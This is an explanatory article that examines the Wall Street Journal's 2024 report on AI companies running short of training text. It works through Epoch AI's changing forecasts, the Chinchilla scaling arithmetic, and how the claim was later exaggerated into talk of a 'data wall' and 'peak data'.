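# The Wall Street Journal's "For Data-Guzzling AI Companies, the Internet Is Too Small" and the claim that AI is running out of data

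## What did the Wall Street Journal article say?

"For Data-Guzzling AI Companies, the Internet Is Too Small" is a 2024 news article by Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal about a possible shortage of text for training artificial intelligence. The newspaper published it online on 1 April and printed it the next day on page B2, under the headline "Internet Is Too Small To Feed AI Ambitions". Seetharaman reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google might soon want more good text than the public internet could supply, and that "some executives and researchers" said this could happen within two years.

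The text goes into large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The research institute Epoch, now Epoch AI, counts a token as about 0.8 English words in *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of its work on the subject. At that rate, a trillion tokens is 800 billion words, or eight million books of 100,000 words each.

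Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies public web pages and gives the archive away. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind that summary, estimates that the archive holds more than 250 billion pages and about 130 trillion tokens. Developers remove duplicates and junk before training, and how much they remove greatly affects when text becomes scarce.

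### The figures and where they came from

The article attributed the two-year figure to unnamed executives and researchers. The Wall Street Journal's *The Internet May Be Too Small for the AI Boom, Researchers Say* (2024), a podcast episode of 15 April with Seetharaman as a guest, likewise attributed it to "some researchers and executives". The worry arose because good text was getting scarce relative to demand and some of the companies that owned it were denying AI developers access.

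Most of the other numbers came from Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch. Villalobos estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its leading model at the time, on up to 12 trillion tokens. OpenAI had not published a figure. Lifehacker's retelling mistakenly gave the estimate as 12 million. Villalobos also estimated that GPT-5 would require 60 to 100 trillion tokens if it followed the trend. In *Bubble Trouble*, the technology critic Ed Zitron gave this estimate as at least five times GPT-4's training data, which matches the bottom of the range.

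Villalobos estimated that even after using all the high-quality data available, a developer could still fall short of this requirement by 10 to 20 trillion tokens or more. Subtracting the shortfall from the requirement gives a supply of 40 to 90 trillion tokens, or less if the shortfall exceeds 20 trillion.

That is hard to reconcile with another of Villalobos's estimates, that perhaps a tenth of Common Crawl is good enough to train on. A tenth of its 130 trillion tokens is 13 trillion, barely more than the estimate for GPT-4 alone. So the supply estimate used to calculate the shortfall must either include a lot of material from outside Common Crawl or use a looser standard of quality. A tenth is also a strict estimate, since Villalobos and colleagues considered 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text usable in their 2024 revision.

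Zitron objected at the time that "high-quality" had no clear definition. Epoch had roughly defined it in 2022 as text that had already passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers, professional editing for news, or upvotes from many readers for a web page. That definition was based on where text came from rather than how much a model gains from it, and Epoch's researchers were losing confidence in it by the spring of 2024.

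Seetharaman reported that in 2022 Villalobos and colleagues had put the chance of demand for high-quality text exceeding supply at 50% by mid-2024 and 90% by 2026. This fairly represents the 2022 paper, whose projection from past dataset growth has a median date of mid-2024 and a 90% interval that ends in late 2025. Seetharaman added that the researchers had since become more optimistic and planned to move the date to 2028.

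So the article contained two forecasts, one of about 2026 from unnamed people and one of 2028 from the researcher whose numbers it used in the rest of the piece. Two weeks later, Katyanna Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, was more optimistic than either forecast. He expected enough public data to remain "five or six years from now", which means 2029 or 2030.

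### Why a larger model calls for more text

OpenAI had not announced how much text it would use to train GPT-5. Villalobos's estimate of 60 to 100 trillion tokens is an extrapolation that depends on the Chinchilla scaling laws.

A developer planning a training run has a computing budget, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that the run can use. The developer can use it for a bigger model (more parameters) or more text (more tokens). Until 2022 most developers chose bigger models, following 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who advised that with ten times the computing a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

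Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They analysed the results in three ways. In one, they fixed the computing budget, varied the size of the model, and looked for the size with the lowest error. In another they fitted an equation to all the runs:

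L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. If a developer enlarges only the model, the third term stays the same, so past a certain point extra computing barely reduces the error. All three analyses led to nearly the same advice, which was to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion.

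The researchers then tested the advice by building Chinchilla, a large model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, 20 to 1, became the rule of thumb. Together with a standard approximation for the cost of training, it gives the amount of text for any budget. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, so the total computing is C = 6ND. With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Putting the second equation into the first gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

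D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues use the example of a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which D is about 13 trillion tokens. This is close to the article's figure of 12 trillion for GPT-4. The same formula can be used to calculate how much computing the GPT-5 estimates imply.

| Tokens | Parameters at 20 to 1 | Computing (FLOP) | Multiple of 5 × 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 trillion | 0.65 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
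| 60 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | about 20 |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 60 |

The estimate for GPT-5 therefore depends on how much computing OpenAI uses. It assumes that OpenAI's next model gets 20 to 60 times the computing of a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that OpenAI uses that computing in the Chinchilla proportions. In those proportions, text grows with the square root of computing, so a model with a quarter of the computing would still need half the text.

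The choice of rule matters just as much. Under the 2020 advice, a developer using 20 to 60 times the computing would need only two to three times as much text, or roughly 28 to 37 trillion tokens. By Villalobos's supply figures, a developer could probably have found that much. The fear of a shortage therefore comes largely from the Chinchilla result.

The evidence for the result is good at the scale Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but none of their 400 models was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, and 60 to 100 trillion is 120 to 200 times as many. The ratio itself is also approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the figure of 20 as a calibration to real training runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted equation.

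Developers also have reasons to depart from the ratio. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many companies overtrain them, meaning they use more text than the rule prescribes. Epoch AI estimated that Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the prescribed amount. A company short of text could do the opposite and use its extra computing to train a model with more parameters, though the model would perform somewhat worse. The figure of 60 to 100 trillion tokens is for a developer that follows both the trend and the rule, and developers don't have to follow either.

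### The remedies, and the comparison with oil

Much of the article covers companies' efforts to avoid the shortage. OpenAI had discussed training GPT-5 on transcripts of public YouTube videos, which it would make with Whisper, its speech-recognition tool. In Epoch's 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people upload between 130 billion and 1.3 trillion spoken words to YouTube each year, or about 0.16 to 1.6 trillion tokens. At the top of that range, ten years of uploads would come to about 16 trillion tokens, enough to cover a shortfall of 10 trillion but not one of 20 trillion. At the bottom, they would cover little of either. The usable amount would be smaller still, since nobody would want to train on every video.

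Developers could also get more out of the text they already have. Seetharaman spoke to Ari Morcos, the founder of DatologyAI, which builds tools for choosing training data. One technique is curriculum learning, in which developers feed text to a model in a deliberate order in the hope that it will form better connections between concepts. This could halve the amount of data needed, according to The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet*, which drew on Seetharaman's reporting. If that held at the scale of GPT-5, the model would need 30 to 50 trillion tokens, and by Villalobos's figures there would be no shortfall. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated this at anything close to that scale.

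OpenAI was also considering a data market, in which it would pay text owners according to their material's value to a model. Payment could bring back some of the text that owners had withdrawn and give people a reason to write more, but it wouldn't directly increase the amount of text that already exists.

The most disputed remedy was synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models produce. OpenAI and Anthropic were both experimenting with it. Seetharaman passed on a comparison with "inbreeding" and the warning from some researchers that a model fed on the output of models can end up producing nonsense, a failure they call "model collapse". (Whether this happens in practice is a question for the evidence of later years.)

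Seetharaman also noted that many people who study the problem expected solutions to turn up. Villalobos was one of them, and compared the worry to "peak oil", the prediction that the world's oil production would soon peak and then decline, hurting the economy.

Four months later, the historian Niall Ferguson and the researcher John-Clark Levin developed the same comparison at length in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (2024). They argued that forecasts of peak oil kept failing because oil companies pump the light crude near the surface first, then drill deeper and fracture shale when prices rise. They expected data to follow the same course, and thought the industry was about to run out only of cheap data. In their comparison, the light crude is the free, tidy text on the public web. They expected that as AI earns more money, developers will be able to afford paywalled media, company databases,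 medical records and paper archives that nobody has scanned.

The economics of this are plausible, but the hidden reserves may not help much. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, enough to bring the total stock of text to about three quadrillion. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand for text was growing so fast. Developers are also unlikely to get all of it, since much of it is private and it belongs to rival companies. Its quality is probably lower than that of ordinary web pages, too.

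Unlike oil, text isn't used up when a company trains a model on it, so that company and its competitors can all use it again. Villalobos was trying to estimate when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the whole supply of good public text. After that, a developer would still have all of that text but would have to look elsewhere for more.

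## How did Epoch estimate when text would run out, and why did the date move?

Epoch's forecasts compare the stock, which is the total amount of public human-written text that exists at a given time, with the size of the largest datasets that developers use to train language models. Epoch's researchers project both into the future and look for the year in which the datasets become as large as the stock. They call that point full use.

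The lines cross because training sets are growing much faster than the internet. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla told Quach that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data in training sets by 200%, or tripling. So the date depends mainly on how much usable text exists and how fast datasets are growing towards that amount. Epoch revised its estimate of usable text a great deal between 2022 and 2024.

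### The 2022 estimate

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text, which they still defined by its origin. They started with the parts they could count, which they put at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words for digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion for scientific papers, and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion for public computer code. Those sources made up 30 to 50% of existing high-quality datasets, so the researchers scaled up the total to include the rest, mostly selected web pages.

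The result was about 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens), with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words. The largest datasets at the time had about 2 trillion words, so developers could still make them four or five times as large.

Some of the inputs were shaky. In the appendix, one of the researchers wrote "I don't trust this estimate" about a figure for the number of books published each year.

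They then projected demand in two ways. Extending the past growth of datasets gave 2024.5, the mid-2024 date in the Wall Street Journal article. But they thought this trend could be misleading, because computing had grown abnormally fast in the previous decade. So they also projected how much computing developers would have and used the Chinchilla scaling laws to calculate how much text they would need, which gave 2024.1. The agreement between the two dates is weaker support than it looks, because both use the same estimate of the stock, and datasets that more than double every year close a fourfold gap quickly under almost any assumptions.

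For low-quality text, which includes social media posts and most other writing online, the two methods gave medians of 2032 and 2040. The researchers summed this up as 2030 to 2050.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) warned that all their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions". They assumed that trends in data use and production would continue, and that nobody would make a major advance in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. They estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow growth in the computing used for training by 2040.

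That figure is an informal judgement, the geometric mean of answers from some of Epoch's staff. Still, the researchers clearly didn't think that full use meant the end of scaling. They thought developers were about as likely as not to reach it by mid-2024, but put the chance of a serious slowdown from lack of data in the following 16 years at 20%. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that scaling would stall for lack of data at only 10%.

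### The 2024 estimate, step by step

For the June 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find, instead of adding up books and papers as they had before. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web.

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so they inferred it from search results. Suppose a word appears on 1% of a large sample of web pages, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it. If the sample is typical, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The researchers did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. (Common Crawl's archive has about as many, but only about 75 billion unique addresses.)

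The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The calculation is then

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The researchers ran a simulation that drew each input from a range of values. Those ranges are lopsided, which probably explains why the median is higher than the result of the simple multiplication.

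As a check, they also estimated the stock from how much people write. They estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, assumed the average user writes the same amount every year, and added up all the years since the internet began. This gave about 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes private posts and messages, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web, and the 510 trillion estimate is well below it.

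Epoch next excluded low-quality text. By 2024, it considered one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it produced a better model. In one experiment Epoch drew on, researchers used the usual methods to filter Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size, then got the best model by discarding half of what was left. In another, filtering removed only about 30% of a web dataset. From such results, Epoch estimated that 10 to 40% of the text was usable, or 51 to 204 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens.

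Finally, they allowed for repetition. A developer can make several passes through the same text, though the model learns less each time. Experiments by other researchers suggested that repetition could at most match the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5 because the full benefit would take an impractical number of passes.

The result is the effective stock, the amount of new text that would be as useful as training repeatedly on the good text. If a fifth of the web is good enough, the good text comes to about 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying by 3 to 5 gives 300 to 500 trillion. The paper's main chart shows an effective stock of around 400 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues gave 300 trillion in their summary, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. At the rate datasets were growing, the difference changes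 the forecast by only about four months.

On the demand side, the researchers fitted a trend line to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets had grown 2.4 times a year. The largest datasets in early 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. Growing at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in

log(300/10) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

or about the start of 2028. As in 2022, the researchers made a second projection from the growth of computing. They expected a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, for which the Chinchilla rule calls for about 400 trillion tokens. Combining the two projections gave a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

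Because demand grows so fast, even large errors in the estimated stock of text move the date by only a few years. Doubling the stock delays full use by less than ten months. By the same calculation, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would be fully used in late 2026, and one of 1,000 trillion in 2029. The growth rate matters about as much. Epoch AI reports on its page of dataset size trends that language model datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and at that rate a developer would reach 300 trillion tokens by late 2026.

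The model's biggest weakness, which Villalobos and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022, is that it still makes no allowance for better data efficiency. They cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that reduction comes from learning more from the same text, but nobody knew how much. If it is a large share, developers could keep improving their models at the same pace while their datasets grew more slowly.

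### How overtraining brings the date forward

The median estimate of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training, but many companies overtrain. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's revenues and costs and found that overtraining by up to 100 times could be profitable, depending on how much demand grows as AI models improve.

Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter. It doesn't take five times as much text, because the developer also makes the model smaller to stay within the same computing budget. If k is the factor, then D = 20kN, and putting that into C = 6ND gives

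D = √(20kC/6)

so the text needed grows with the square root of k. Fivefold overtraining needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much. With datasets growing two to two and a half times a year, the first brings full use forward by about a year, to 2027, and the second by about three years, to 2025.

Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B tenfold, which takes about 3.2 times as much text as compute-optimal training with the same amount of compute. If every leading developer did the same, they would be using all the available text in 2026 or early 2027, so Epoch's central date would be too late.

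### Why the date moved by four years

The date moved because Epoch's researchers changed their minds about how much of the web was worth training on, not because the web had grown. Villalobos and colleagues gave two reasons for the change.

The first was about web text. In 2022 Epoch had assumed that a good dataset was roughly half web text and half curated text, such as books and papers. Curated text is scarce, which limited the estimate to about 10 trillion tokens. In 2023 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections. Developers no longer needed to match web text with an equal amount of curated text, so Epoch's estimate of the stock rose fivefold.

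The 2022 estimate counted each text once. The second change, based on experiments published in 2023, was to allow for models training on the same text several times, which raised the effective stock by another two to five times.

Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, a little short of the 2024 figure of 300 trillion. Language may explain part of the remaining difference. In 2022 the researchers described their stock as English text, whereas the 2024 estimate covers the whole indexed web, and only about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. The estimated stock grew about thirtyfold between the two estimates, and datasets growing 2.4 times a year take almost four years to grow that much, which accounts for the entire shift in the date from 2024 to 2028.

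In their 2022 summary, Villalobos and colleagues suggested that developers might learn to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources. Penedo and colleagues did more or less that the following year, which made the 2022 estimate wrong. The 2024 estimate could fail in the same way, since it also depends on what researchers currently know how to do with text.

The Wall Street Journal article appeared between the two estimates. Its figures for GPT-5 imply a supply of 40 to 90 trillion tokens, well above the 11 trillion estimated in 2022 and well below the 300 trillion estimated in June 2024. A tenth of the indexed web, the strictest share in Epoch's range, is 51 trillion tokens, which falls within the article's implied range. This suggests that the article's supply already included ordinary web text but not the gain from repeating it, though Villalobos may have calculated it differently.

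If so, this may also explain why the article gave two dates. Datasets of 10 trillion tokens, growing 2.4 times a year, would reach 40 to 90 trillion between late 2025 and late 2026, close to the two-year estimate from the unnamed executives and researchers. Counting repetition as well moves the date to 2028, the year Villalobos gave.

### What Epoch expected after full use

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue after AI developers had used all the available text. They calculated that enlarging the model alone, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, could bring the same gains as about 100 times more computing under normal scaling before the gains leveled off.

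Epoch's researchers thought that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, such as synthetic data, learning from images and video, and better data efficiency. They expected developers to find them, partly because companies were spending far more on computing than on data and could shift money from computing to data. According to Fortune (2024), they thought paying millions of people to write text was unlikely to be an economical way to improve models. Fortune also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model was to generate a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data and feed them back in.

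In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compared data with three other possible limits on scaling: electric power, chip production and communication delays in large computing clusters. Epoch concluded that developers could probably carry out training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and that power would probably limit them first, followed by chips.

For text alone, the researchers compared about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web with about 15 trillion in the largest known datasets, which left room for about 30 times more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer using that much more text would also use 30 times more parameters, and so 900 times more computing. With computing growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in about five years, or 2029. The researchers called this point a "data wall". The date is a year later than the June estimate,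 but the calculation is cruder because it doesn't exclude poor pages or allow for training on the same text more than once.

Epoch then added the images and video on the internet, which it estimated at about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting each image and each second of video as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the conversion into tokens, Epoch arrived at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030.

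The range is too wide to tell us much. A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, which is twice the bottom of the range and a small fraction of the top. The researchers called data the most uncertain of the four limits. Much depends on whether training on video improves a model's language and reasoning, and they acknowledged little research on this.

In June, Villalobos and colleagues had said that images and video would not change their conclusions much. That is compatible with Epoch AI's view in August that tripling the available data was plausible, because at the rate datasets were growing, three times as much data would delay full use by only a year or two. The delay is small compared with the forecast's six-year interval, but it could be enough for the data to last until 2030.

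The August estimate left out synthetic data because the evidence for it was mixed. The researchers did roughly calculate that generating good enough data would about double the computing power needed for a training run. If this worked across many subjects, developers could use extra computing power to make more data whenever they needed it.

By September 2025, synthetic data had become central to Epoch's case. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for public human-written text and estimated that datasets were growing 2.7 times a year. According to the report, developers would probably exhaust the traditional sources of pretraining text soon, but computing would keep growing.

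Epoch's main new evidence was reasoning training, in which a model is trained after pretraining on problems whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, and Epoch cited an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated text. This kind of training can use a lot of computing with very little new human writing. It works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch was unsure how far the benefits would spread to other subjects.

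The table shows how the estimates changed. The amounts measure different things, so only those for effective stock are directly comparable.

| Date | Quantity estimated | Stock | Full use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | High-quality text, each text counted once | About 11 trillion tokens (9 trillion words) | 2024 |
| April 2024 | Supply implied by the Wall Street Journal article (inference) | 40 to 90 trillion tokens | 2028, the date Villalobos planned to adopt |
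| June 2024 | Effective stock of public text | 300 trillion tokens (100 to 1,000 trillion) | 2028 (2026 to 2032) |
| August 2024 | Text on the indexed web, unfiltered | 500 trillion tokens | About 2029 |
| August 2024 | Effective stock of text, images, video and audio by 2030 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | No date given |
| September 2025 | Public human-written text | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | Possibly before 2030 |

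## Was Epoch misreported, and how did the claim become a "data wall"?

Seetharaman reported Epoch's work accurately in the body of the Wall Street Journal article, but the headline and opening made the shortage sound closer and more complete than Epoch's researchers believed.

Part of the trouble is that the article gave the two-year figure from unnamed executives and researchers before it mentioned Villalobos's plan to move Epoch's date to 2028. Someone who read only the opening would have come away with 2026. That date wasn't absurd, since the interval Epoch published two months later ran from 2026 to 2032. But it was an 80% interval, which leaves only about a 10% chance of the data being fully used before 2026.

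The headline was less accurate. Villalobos thought GPT-5 might need 60 to 100 trillion tokens, and in June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion, at least five times as much. The internet would be too small only after developers discarded most of its text, as they do for good reasons. Seetharaman explained that high-quality text was the scarce part, but neither the online headline nor the printed one mentioned quality.

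Seetharaman also left out Epoch's 2022 estimate that low-quality text would last until 2030 to 2050. A more serious omission was the 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, because this was Epoch's estimate of how much a shortage would matter. Readers learned that demand had a 90% chance of exceeding supply by 2026, but not that the same researchers thought a serious slowdown unlikely. (The estimate was almost a year and a half old, which may be why Seetharaman didn't use it.)

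Epoch's researchers had used alarming language themselves. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that high-quality text would run out soon, "likely before 2026". In the conclusion they wrote that, if their assumptions were correct, data would become the main bottleneck for scaling and AI progress might slow as a result, though they immediately gave reasons for doubt. In 2024 they argued that public human-written text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade". Seetharaman could write a worrying story from this without exaggerating. The article also included several details that a more sensational writer would have cut, including Epoch's growing optimism and Villalobos's comparison with peak oil.

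### How the forecast changed in the retelling

Other writers were less careful. Lifehacker wrote that, by some industry estimates, AI companies would "run out of internet" in about two years. Seetharaman's sources had made the much weaker claim that demand for good text could exceed supply.

The Week kept the point about quality but used the old date. Devika Rao reported that AI could exhaust the internet's high-quality text "as soon as 2026", and attributed this to Epoch without mentioning 2028. Seetharaman's article, which Rao quoted on synthetic data and curriculum learning, included the newer date. Rao also quoted MIT Technology Review and Singularity Hub on the shortage, and may have taken the date 2026 from one of them.

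Zitron changed the claim most, turning a forecast about the next two years into a barrier that AI had already reached. *Bubble Trouble*, published the same week as the article, opens with the cautious version, that "some believe" good text will run out within two years. A few paragraphs later, Zitron writes that the AI boom needs "several multitudes more" high-quality data than exists "to progress past the point we're currently at".

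The article's figures don't support this. By Villalobos's estimates, GPT-5 would need roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times the supply. Zitron may have confused this with the comparison between models, in which GPT-5 needs at least five times as much data as GPT-4.

Zitron made a more interesting argument about supply. AI companies need people to write more, he argued, but thousands of journalists had lost their jobs and AI-generated text was filling the web, so the stock of human writing might grow more slowly. Epoch's date hardly depends on new writing, though. If people had stopped adding text to the internet altogether in 2024, the stock in 2028 would be about a quarter smaller than at Sevilla's growth rate of 7% a year. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the size of the whole stock only about four months sooner.

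The Associated Press covered Epoch's revised paper the day it came out, in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024). The article gave the full range of 2026 to 2032 and explained that Epoch had moved its earlier date, but the headline on the PBS website gave only "as early as 2026". Fortune ran the same story under a more dramatic headline, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, and named Google and Meta as the companies in danger. The word "bottleneck" came from Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, who told O'Brien that when you are short of data, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", but didn't predict disaster for anyone.

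Besiroglu also compared the search for text to a gold rush that uses up a natural resource. This comparison has the same flaw as the one with oil.

O'Brien also wrote that developers had learned to "overtrain" on the same sources several times. Overtraining in the usual sense brings forward the date when all the available text has been used, while repeating the same text delays it. A reader who confused the two would get the effect backwards.

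In 2026, at least one website still repeated the date from Epoch's 2022 forecast. The anonymous writer of *The Data Wall*, a page on a little-known website with an update in June 2026, said Epoch AI projected that high-quality public text "was exhausted before 2026". Epoch's researchers had replaced that estimate two years earlier, and the writer also presented a forecast as something that had already happened. One page can't show how common the mistake is, and other writers were using newer figures.

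Depue, citing Epoch's 2024 figure, wrote in *A Stargate for Data* that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. That is a smaller error, but it still overstates the amount of text, because Epoch's figure includes the benefit of training on the same text several times. The text itself comes to roughly 100 trillion tokens or less. In March 2026, Quartz turned from the amount of data to the kind. It argued that even if AI companies could still copy the whole public web, they would need data that had never been made public or didn't exist yet.

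### What did people mean by a "data wall" and "peak data"?

The worry predates both phrases. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications* that a shortage of data would soon limit language models, and Villalobos and colleagues cited the post as background to their first forecast.

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what the explanation would be if scaling stopped working before AI reached human level. Amodei distinguished practical obstacles, such as running out of data or computing, from a failure of the scaling laws themselves. He said that, looked at "very naively", developers weren't far from running out of data, but he guessed that this would "not be a blocker" because there were many other sources and many ways to generate more. He wouldn't go into details, and added that it might be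 better if data did turn out to be a blocker.

This fits the 10% chance he gave that year that a lack of data would stall scaling. In July 2025 he gave a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. That estimate was about progress in general, so it doesn't mean he had become twice as worried about data.

By June 2024 people were calling the problem a "data wall". Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about how fast he expected AI to advance. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which he took to be nearly all the useful text on the internet. That same month, Epoch estimated that the usable part of the web held 51 to 204 trillion tokens, enough for datasets about 3 to 14 times the size of Llama 3's without repeating any text. Aschenbrenner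 still expected very rapid progress and thought most commentators were badly underestimating it.

JustisMills, a writer on the forum LessWrong, was less confident. In *The Data Wall is Important*, a post of 10 June 2024, JustisMills argued that if the wall was a "hard blocker", it could be very difficult to make AI much stronger. Language models might not be able to improve by producing their own training data, as chess programs had by playing against themselves, because a chess program can check whether it has won. A language model learns to predict human writing, so if it overestimates how often people say "fiddle dee dee", it will use the phrase too often in its synthetic data, and the next model will learn the mistake.

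Even so, JustisMills expected that better tools and small improvements to GPT-4-level models would change the economy a great deal. A data wall in this sense would limit how capable AI becomes without making existing AI less useful.

A reader commenting on *The Data Wall is Important* disagreed about what "data wall" meant. The reader argued that developers don't literally run out of data because they can train on it again, at least if they want the most capable model and not a small, cheap one. Two months later, Epoch's researchers used the phrase more specifically to mean full use of the text on the indexed web.

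The phrase "peak data" comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who used it in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because computing power keeps growing while data does not. "We have but one internet," he said, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. According to The Verge's report, which Jonathan Low (2024) reposted, he also said that existing data could take AI further. So he predicted that developers would have to change how they train models, but he didn't say that progress would end.

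The claim that data isn't growing is a slight exaggeration, since data is growing, but much more slowly than computing. Sutskever also compared data to oil, but he treated peak data as a limit that developers had already reached, whereas Villalobos had cited peak oil as an example of a fear that might prove excessive.

Elon Musk made the broadest claim. In an interview streamed on X in January 2025, he said that AI developers had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in training, and that this had happened "basically last year", as Fortune (2025) reported. The longer quotation in Nairametrics (2025) includes the entire internet, every book ever written and all interesting videos. Musk saw synthetic data as the only way to add more.

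The part about books can't be literally true. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that only 2 to 20% of published books existed in digital form, and a developer can't train on a book that nobody has digitised. If Musk meant that the leading companies had used most of the good text they could easily get, his claim was much closer to Sutskever's.

Journalists soon conflated the two men's claims. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) cited both and concluded that, if they were right, AI companies had already used all the available data on the internet. That is a fair reading of Musk, but Sutskever was arguing that there would be no second internet.

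These people agreed only that good public text was scarce, and they differed most on whether that scarcity could stop progress. None of them said that developers had run out of every kind of training data.

| Speaker | Is good public text scarce? | Has one training run used it all? | Is there no data of any kind left? | Will AI progress stall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2023 | Soon, on a naive view | Not yet | No | Unlikely (10% chance from lack of data) |
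| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes | Nearly | No | Possible, but not what he expected |
| JustisMills, June 2024 | Yes | Nearly | No | Possible |
| Sutskever, December 2024 | Yes | Not stated | No | No, but training must change |
| Musk, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, in 2024 | Only synthetic data | No such claim |

Several of the speakers had money at stake. JustisMills pointed out that AI companies would project confidence whether or not they had a solution, because they needed investors and customers to believe they had one. That is a reason to discount Amodei's optimism somewhat. But Sutskever had an interest too, because he had left OpenAI to found a startup with far less money than its largest competitors and stood to benefit if bigger training runs were no longer the best way forward.

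### The reply that most data is private

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds networks for sharing private data, answered Musk and Sutskever in 2025 with *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. It estimated that developers had trained, tested and run AI on less than 0.01% of all data. The rest, more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion trillion bytes), belongs to people, companies and governments, and doubles every two years.

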